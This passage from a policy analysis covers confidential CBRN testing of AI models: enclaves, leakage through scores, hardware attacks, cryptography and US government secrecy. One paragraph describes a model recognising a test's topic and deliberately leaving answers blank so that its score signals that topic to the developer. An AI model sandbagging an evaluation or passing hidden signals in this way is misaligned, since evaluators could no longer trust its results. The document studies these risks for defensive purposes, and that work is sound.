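The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, a public model, with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their Amazon enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per weight. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed copy on an ordinary GPU. In a CBRN test, that gap would be concerning because compression could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

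The enclave was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second while the GPU produced 202. Suppose the Japanese institute asks each of its 200 questions ten times and gets answers of 1,000 tokens. Generating those 2 million tokens would take under three hours on the GPU and nearly 13 days in the enclave. The enclave run would cost about $116 at the team's prices, which is very little for a government, but the delay would matter if a release were due that week.

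Nearly all of this slowdown came from the missing GPU. On the same number of processor cores without an enclave, the model produced 2.04 tokens a second, so the enclave slowed it by only about 10%. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference, based on Schnabl and colleagues' prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that fits the run without an enclave.

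They expected that GPUs with built-in enclave support could cut the overhead to about five times, whereas NVIDIA claims it is under 5%. Google's pilot could have tested NVIDIA's claim by timing the same prompts with and without the protection.

### How much a score can reveal

The agreed output limits how much can leak through it, even if reviewers miss something in the code. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A score out of 200 can take 201 values, from 0 to 200, so it reveals at most:

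log₂(201) ≈ 7.65 bits

If the enclave instead reports whether the model got each question right or wrong, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible reports, so the output can reveal up to 200 bits of information.

Either limit protects the weights very well. The compressed Llama model has about 8 billion four-bit weights, or 32 billion bits. Even if a thief got the full 7.65 bits from every score, copying the model would take more than 4 billion runs.

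Weapons secrets can be much smaller. Picking K out of twelve plausible fixes for Step 4 takes log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits, so one score can carry two secrets of that size.

The developer could learn which of nine topics the questions concern if its model recognised the topic and deliberately left some answers blank to produce a particular score. A score near 60 could mean Topic 3, and a score near 80 could mean Topic 4. The institute might notice that Model X had done much better on a similar public test, but if the developer had received the score, it would already know the topic. The list of permitted operations wouldn't prevent this, because the model sends only its answers out of the enclave.

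The simplest remedy is to send the score only to the institute, which can decide later what to tell the developer. The two sides could also agree to release only "low", "medium" or "high", which reveals at most 1.6 bits of information. This makes the result less useful, because a developer that gets "medium" both before and after adding a filter can't tell whether the filter helped.

They also need to limit the number of runs, because retests could reveal what a single score does not, as they could with NNSA's reports. In principle, 27 scores could carry the full 200 bits.

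The calculation covers only the agreed output. Whoever runs the machine can probably still see how long the test took. Trask and colleagues warn that when many GPUs work together, the timing of their messages could leak information about the model.

### The chip maker and the cloud company

*Double Blind Evals* claims that an enclave could be defeated only if the cloud company and the chip maker colluded. Both sides therefore still have to trust at least one of these companies, and the institute has to ask who the companies are and what they might want.

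In Google's pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. Its services also signed and verified the attestation report, which the technical report acknowledges as a weakness. AVERI was therefore relying on Google to confirm that its prompts were hidden from Google. Google had built some of its software in a way that outsiders couldn't reproduce exactly, and removing all the proprietary code from Gemini's software was too much work for the project. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect or restrict all of this code. That was reasonable for a pilot with unclassified prompts, but a government with a grading guide for Agent Q should probably insist on a cloud that the developer doesn't own and an independent check of the attestation.

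The chip maker is harder to replace. If the secret numbers in its chips leaked, or if it mishandled its certification keys, someone could forge a report for a machine with no protection. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild and check them. An American agency may be comfortable relying on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, but a Chinese institute would have good reason to wonder whether the US government could compel those companies to cooperate.

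Researchers also keep finding ways into enclaves without the manufacturer's help. Schnabl and colleagues cite three attacks on enclave hardware, published between 2021 and 2025. One inferred secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory. Another disrupted the protected program with malicious interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current task to handle something else. The most recent, BadRAM, used memory aliasing, which makes two addresses lead to the same physical location and lets an attacker reach protected data by an unprotected route.

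Manufacturers can often fix such flaws, and the attestation report includes the software version, so an institute can refuse a machine running outdated software. But a fix doesn't help if someone has already stolen the guide. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, which the cloud company's staff have.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on several brands of enclave makes the result more trustworthy, because a forger would have to break all of them. It also makes the questions and weights less secure, because breaking any one enclave is enough to steal them.

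Larger models add another difficulty because they don't fit on one GPU. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80, so the model would need at least 13 of them, all protected and with encrypted connections between them. Google and its partners list this multi-GPU setup as the next thing to build, so the method hasn't yet been tested on a model of the size that most worries governments.

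### Answers that people have to read

An enclave can score a multiple-choice test automatically, but a useful question about Agent Q usually needs a written answer. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and judged them, so the enclave released far more information than a score.

This matters less for the questions than it might seem, because the answers went to the evaluator, which already knew what it had asked. The Japanese institute's experts know K too, so they can read a correct answer without learning anything dangerous. The exception is an answer that goes beyond the grading guide, which is quite possible if the developer supplied a model with reduced safeguards. The institute then has a new hazardous document on its own computers, where the enclave can't protect it.

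The developer gives up more. If it can't see the transcripts, it can't point out that a length limit cut off the best answers or that a grader misread one. It has also given an outsider 200 answers from a product that may not be on sale yet. Nobody could realistically reconstruct the model's weights from these answers, but a competitor who obtained them would learn a good deal about how the model behaves.

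The two sides could put a second model in the enclave to mark the answers and release only the total. The marking would be hard to check, which matters because the International Network's test of AI agents showed how often language models disagree with human graders. A compromise would be to let the institute decrypt ten randomly chosen answers. If the marking model is wrong 25% of the time, the sample has a 94% chance of including at least one mistake. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the chance falls to 40%. A sample with no mistakes would therefore be strong evidence against a 25% error rate, but only weak evidence against a 5% one.

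Some CBRN evaluations don't suit an enclave. An agent task may require internet access, but an enclave protects secrets partly by restricting outgoing messages. Red-teamers change their approach as they go, which is awkward if both sides have to approve every new piece of code. The two sides could, however, agree in advance on a program that accepts any typed message.

### Classified questions

Even if an enclave works, a US agency would need a security official to accredit the whole system before putting classified information in it. That official would have to accept the closed software in the chip and the risk of new attacks. Neither Google nor OpenMined mentions any such approval in their accounts of the pilots. Someone would also have to decide whether the score is classified, since the enclave releases whatever output the two sides agreed on, however much it reveals.

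The US government is studying the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), published on 27 March 2026, announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined to work on evaluations in which the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential. They plan to use PySyft, the OpenMined software used in both the 2024 and 2026 pilots. NIST lists national security, intellectual property and data protection as reasons for confidentiality, but its examples of what CAISI might measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, and it doesn't mention classified systems. The planned results are voluntary standards and advice, so the agreement falls short of a commitment to test for weapons risks in this way.

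Enclaves might be most useful inside a classified network. The network already hides NNSA's questions from the developer, and an enclave on it could hide the weights from NNSA, which would ease the developer's worry about losing control of its model. The developer would need to see the attestation report before sending a key to decrypt the weights, but data doesn't normally leave an isolated network, so an official would have to review the report and carry it out. This seems manageable because the report is a short file that contains none of the questions.

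### Doing it with mathematics alone

Cryptographers have three other ways to compute with secrets, none of which depends on a special chip.

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret into random-looking pieces and gives them to different computers. For example, the developer could split the weight 7 into 20 and −13, keep one piece and send the other to the institute. Nobody can learn anything about the 7 from one piece alone. The computers can add secret numbers by adding their own pieces, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. A language model does billions of multiplications for every token, so exchanging messages takes up most of the running time.

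Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The institute would encrypt its question, the developer would run Model X on the encrypted text, and the institute would decrypt the answer. The weights never leave the developer. However, the encrypted numbers are much larger than the originals, and each calculation adds a little random error that the computer must repeatedly remove before it ruins the answer.

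A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. A developer could run the test on its own computers and prove that a particular model gave the answers, without revealing the weights. This would stop a developer from lying about its score on a hashed test. But the developer still has to see the questions, so the technique protects only the developer's data.

| Method | Hides the questions from the developer? | Hides the weights from the evaluator? | Shows which model ran? | Main cost |
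|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under 5% with a suitable GPU, according to NVIDIA |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Constant messages between the computers |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Arithmetic on very large encrypted numbers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Yes | "Orders of magnitude slower", according to Schnabl and colleagues |

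The Japanese institute's 2 million tokens took under three hours to process on one GPU with a small model. A cryptographic method 100 times slower would take about 11 days, and one 10,000 times slower about three years. Faster techniques will shorten these times, but frontier models are also far larger than the one in this example. For now, cryptography seems better suited to small tasks around an evaluation, such as comparing two institutes' short answers, than to running the model.

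### A host that both sides trust

If both sides trust a third party, they can avoid most of these measures by giving it the questions and the model and letting it run the test. NIST began to offer something similar in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside experts can send NIST datasets and developers can send it models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, reports the results to both groups, and ensures that nobody trains a model on the questions. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and test models that handle images as well as text.

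A host that can see both the questions and the models can read transcripts, correct marking errors and notice that a length limit was too short, none of which is easy in an enclave. It also holds both in one place, so it is an attractive target for theft. For a domestic CBRN test, such a host may still be the better choice because the US government already employs people who can lawfully see both.

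Having one agency hold both the questions and the model weights works less well across borders. Japan might not want an American agency to read its questions about Agent Q, and an American developer might not want a Japanese agency to hold its weights. They would have to find a third country that both trusted with the questions and the weights, or use an enclave and trust the chip maker instead.

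## How much to publish, and who checks secret results

Other people want to see the results of testing Model X on Agent Q. The developer needs more than a one-line summary to fix the model, but almost no one else should see the full transcripts.

### Three levels of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for biology evaluations, based on discussions among the industry body's member companies.

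The public would learn the research question, the general field, the type of test, the background of any human participants, the main results and the study's limitations. For Model X, the public finding might read: "We asked Model X 100 private questions about fixing failed biology experiments. It got 62 right, and specialists averaged 35. We rate its biological risk as high without safeguards and medium with them. This was a written test, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do in a laboratory." This lets other scientists judge how seriously to take the result and gives an attacker very little help.

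Trusted experts, who for the Forum include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important suppliers, would get a more detailed version. They might read: "In our scenario, two people with science degrees make Agent Q by Route 2 in a rented laboratory. With a search tool and further training, Model X solved most of the problems that usually stop such people, including the one at Step 4." An expert could then object that amateurs would never choose Route 2, which would improve the next test. The Forum would keep this version from the public partly because of "attention hazards", the risk that a report gives someone an idea they wouldn't otherwise have had.

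The last version is for those who need it to make a decision, chiefly the developer, the evaluator and sometimes national-security agencies. It might read, "Model X recommends Condition K for Step 4 in 8 of 10 attempts. Its filter misses the question if the user words it as P. We attach the questions and grading guide." The developer can use these details to repair the filter. The Forum thinks the risks of showing such details even to trusted experts outweigh the benefits. It would let those experts know that some model has a weakness, but without naming the model or describing the method.

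The tiers are designed so that an evaluator shares information with a wider audience only when highly confident that this will cause no harm.

### When the result decides the level

The Forum lets the level of published detail depend on what the test found. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the evaluator may publish little more than the overall risk level. Some of the experts the Forum consulted want developers to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim and the test found nothing that must be kept secret.

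That is only partly true for Agent Q. The grading guide contains Condition K whether or not Model X can identify it, so the guide is just as dangerous when the result is reassuring. The transcripts would be safer, but an attacker could still learn from a wrong answer which cure to skip.

The amount of detail can also give the result away. Suppose one test in five finds a dangerous ability, and an institute publishes a long report after 90% of reassuring results but only 10% of worrying ones. A reader who sees a short report can work out the chance that the result was worrying:

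(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The reader's estimate has risen from 20% to 69%, although the institute has disclosed nothing. This matters little if the institute publishes the risk level anyway, as the Forum recommends. An institute that wants to keep the risk level secret should choose the length and format of its report before it runs the test.

A bigger weakness is that nobody outside the developer has to agree with its choice of tier. A developer could hide an embarrassing result by calling it too hazardous to make public, and the public couldn't tell. The Forum also doesn't settle who counts as trusted. It mentions "relevant government agencies" but doesn't say whether the Kenyan or Japanese institute would be among them.

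### The American reports stop

In 2026 the US government began publishing less about its own testing. A week after the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the web page describing the agreements had disappeared.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal cited unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.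 CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

The evidence for this instruction is fairly good but mostly indirect. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross on 26 June, asking him to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports. Both letters relied on press accounts, so they don't independently confirm the story. But AP also found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and the White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about it.

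The halt was only partial. On 23 July the American and British institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It includes a chart comparing how often Kimi K3 and other models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, as earlier ones had. If he is right, fear of helping attackers can't be the whole explanation, because a score for hacking ability seems more useful to an attacker than a score for propaganda.

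It's unclear how much CBRN information the public lost. The reports from CAISI that Budd and Khanna describe cover security flaws, hacking and censorship in Chinese models. The pause matters for CBRN mainly because it shows how easily officials can stop a testing body from publishing. CAISI has little protection against such pressure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, which observers attributed partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned in July. According to AP's unnamed sources, CAISI officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told AP that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought it might bring CAISI more influence and money.

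### A secret test for hacking ability

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order doesn't create a CBRN benchmark, but it is a useful example of how a government might run a secret test.

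The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets, and it shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

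The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that the review could miss risks if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the framework excludes open models. A CBRN test with the same exemption would miss open models, which are the hardest to fix after release.

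The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", which doesn't reveal what the reviewers found.

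The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

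The government has thus kept secret both the benchmark and the process for making and appealing decisions. There is a good reason to hide the benchmark, because it could show attackers how to measure and improve their own hacking tools. It's harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which agency makes a decision or how a company can appeal. Five Democratic senators asked about these points on 3 August. They wanted a public framework, and an unclassified reply to their questions with a classified annex if necessary. A government could divide a CBRN framework in the same way, putting the rules in the public part and everything about Step 4 in the annex.

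### What secrecy protects

The main reason to keep CBRN results secret is that a detailed score or a verified answer could do harm. Secrecy also makes companies more willing to submit unreleased models to a voluntary scheme, and it protects informants whose reports prompted a test.

Spies can still obtain results that are withheld from the public. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become a target. A secret programme has to spend money guarding its files, and it may get less outside help in noticing when it has failed.

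### What secrecy hides

Testers find fewer of their mistakes when nobody else can check their work. The International Network's first joint exercise exposed Singapore's faulty maths score only because two other teams had run the same test and could read the transcripts. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the executive order for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch an error.

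Secrecy also makes it hard to settle disputes, such as the one over the emergency order of 12 June that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards that worked only for some requests. The government let it restore both models on 30 June. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the two sides lacked a shared factual basis and improvised the rules. Outsiders had even less information and couldn't tell whether officials had overreacted to a small flaw or the company had played down a large one.

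The same uncertainty makes unsupported claims easier to make. A company can say the government reviewed its model and let customers assume the model did well, and a government can call its tests rigorous. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption as well as avoidable mistakes. Nobody has shown that either has happened under the framework, but secrecy would make both difficult to show.

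Secrecy also hurts users, because a hospital or university can't consider secret findings when deciding whether to buy a chatbot. Budd, who supports a larger role for the NSA, praised CAISI for publishing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, because businesses could then avoid them.

Foreign partners have to guess how good the testing was. Suppose one new frontier model in five can give significant help with Agent Q. A careful institute spots 80% of those models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If it reports that Model X gives no significant help, the chance that Model X is dangerous anyway is:

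(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

A careless institute that spots only 40% of dangerous models would send Kenya the same sentence, but the chance that the model is dangerous would be about 14%. Kenya can't tell a 5% risk from a 14% risk without knowing how often the testers miss dangerous models. A partner that knew this rate could disclose it without revealing anything about Agent Q.

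### Assessors with clearances

One remedy is to let outsiders with clearances see the secret material. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September includes weaker outside checks. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to audits, third-party evaluations, and internal controls in areas including biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord is one page long and voluntary. AP notes that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, and that AI companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or drop the evaluator. Such an auditor could check that a company has a filter and that someone monitors it, but couldn't compare the filter with NNSA's classified findings unless the government let it read them.

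Liu's proposal avoids the problem of auditors who depend on the company they audit. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the models. These are independent organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that her arrangement would take extra time and resources.

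For a CBRN test, this kind of assessor could re-mark a sample of transcripts, look for length limits that cut off good answers, and check that officials applied the same threshold to every company. It could then publish a sentence like "We re-marked 50 transcripts and agreed with the original grade on 47." Kenya would learn something about the quality of the marking without learning anything about Step 4.

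The assessor could also estimate how often the testers miss a dangerous model. Suppose it teaches ten models the solution to a harmless problem that resembles Step 4, mixes them with models that don't know it, and asks the testers to find the ones that do. If they find eight of the ten, their true success rate is probably above 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The assessor would need several times as many models to give Kenya a useful figure, and the testers might do worse on a real weapons problem.

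These centres are more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so under Liu's plan the department would choose and pay the organisations that check its own agency's work. The problem would be worse for nuclear testing. The obvious people to check NNSA's grading are specialists at the weapons laboratories, which are also federally funded research centres and are sponsored by NNSA. It might be better for a different department, or Congress, to choose the assessor and receive its report.

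The centres Liu names have experience in AI and cybersecurity, but a biology test would need an assessor with its own virologists, and few people understand both weapons and language models. If the assessor borrows the original testers' questions and experts, it may repeat their mistakes. The public and foreign institutes would also have to trust a report without being able to read most of it.

### A standing classified channel

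Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is more concerned with what companies and governments don't tell each other. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where people with security clearances from both sides would exchange secrets, starting with biological risks. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and what their models can do, but not logs that identify users. Intelligence agencies would describe what real attackers are trying to do. The centre would also run classified evaluations.

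Such a channel would be a good check on threat scenarios. Suppose a developer tests Model X on Route 2 because its experts think amateurs would choose that route. An intelligence analyst may know that the only group to try making Agent Q chose Route 1. Without the channel, the developer might spend a year strengthening safeguards against the wrong route. The developer could also correct the analyst. For example, the analyst may believe that a chatbot gave K to the group, when the company's records show that it gave them M, which doesn't work.

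Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and rare, so few people could use secret intelligence directly. She suggests a small core of cleared experts and one-time briefings for others. For everyone else, officials would write "tear-line" reports, which put less secret text below a line. Above the line, a report might read: "Group G asked Model X about Step 4 on 3 May, according to an informant." Below it, the company's engineers would read: "Someone is presenting weapons work as routine laboratory troubleshooting. Review recent conversations of this kind." The engineers can act on this, although without the details above the line they may search for the wrong kind of troubleshooting.

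The law also discourages companies from sharing information. A company that passes on controlled weapons information risks penalties under export rules, so saying nothing is often safer. Rival companies that pool information also risk breaking competition law. Hersman thinks that a formal body with a clear mandate would reduce both problems, but that Congress may have to change the export rules.

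The channel would be much less useful for checking public claims. Hersman wants firewalls that stop the government from using shared threat data to punish companies, because companies would otherwise have good reason to share less. She also suggests that companies and government govern the centre together. Both conditions seem necessary to get companies to take part. But if a developer told the public that a model was harmless and told the centre that it wasn't, people who knew about the contradiction might be unable to pass the evidence to a regulator. Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the centre, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee's staff, would need the right to inspect its files and report false public statements.

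Foreign institutes would benefit only slowly. Hersman thinks a fully joint body would take too long to negotiate. She would rather link the American centre to existing networks, and perhaps later to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Five Eyes link would include three members of the International Network besides the United States, but leave out Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and the EU.

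### Publishing the method and the decision

An institute can also keep its test items secret and publish how it tests and what it decides. Scale AI kept its DualChem chemistry questions private but still reported a worrying pattern. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they didn't. A developer can start addressing this problem without seeing the questions. Outsiders still have to trust Scale that the questions resemble the ones that matter and that its experts rated the risks sensibly.

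For Agent Q, the institute would have to word its published threshold carefully, because "at least 7 out of 10 on Step 4" would reveal which step matters. It could instead publish a general version, such as "the model can solve most of the problems that usually stop a beginner", but this would leave it more room to bend the rule. To address this, the institute could give the exact threshold to a cleared assessor before the test.

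It could also publish a hash of the complete test file, including the exact threshold and a long random string. An attacker could guess a short answer and check it against its hash, but he couldn't guess the whole file. If the assessor hashes the file a year later and gets the same result, she knows that nobody swapped hard questions for easy ones after seeing Model X's score. She still has to read the questions to judge whether they were good.

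After the test, the institute could publish a decision such as "Model X, version of 3 May, crossed the threshold on 10 June." Anyone could then ask whether the developer added safeguards before the release, and why a more capable model from another company didn't cross the same threshold. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told AP that the government should explain such decisions in public because they affect everyone.

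The institute should sometimes delay announcing even the decision, chiefly when Model X is already on sale and its filter doesn't work. It could wait until the developer has fixed the filter, but it should set a deadline in advance, such as the 12 months the Forum suggests for specific weaknesses. Otherwise a developer that never fixes the problem would never have to admit to it.
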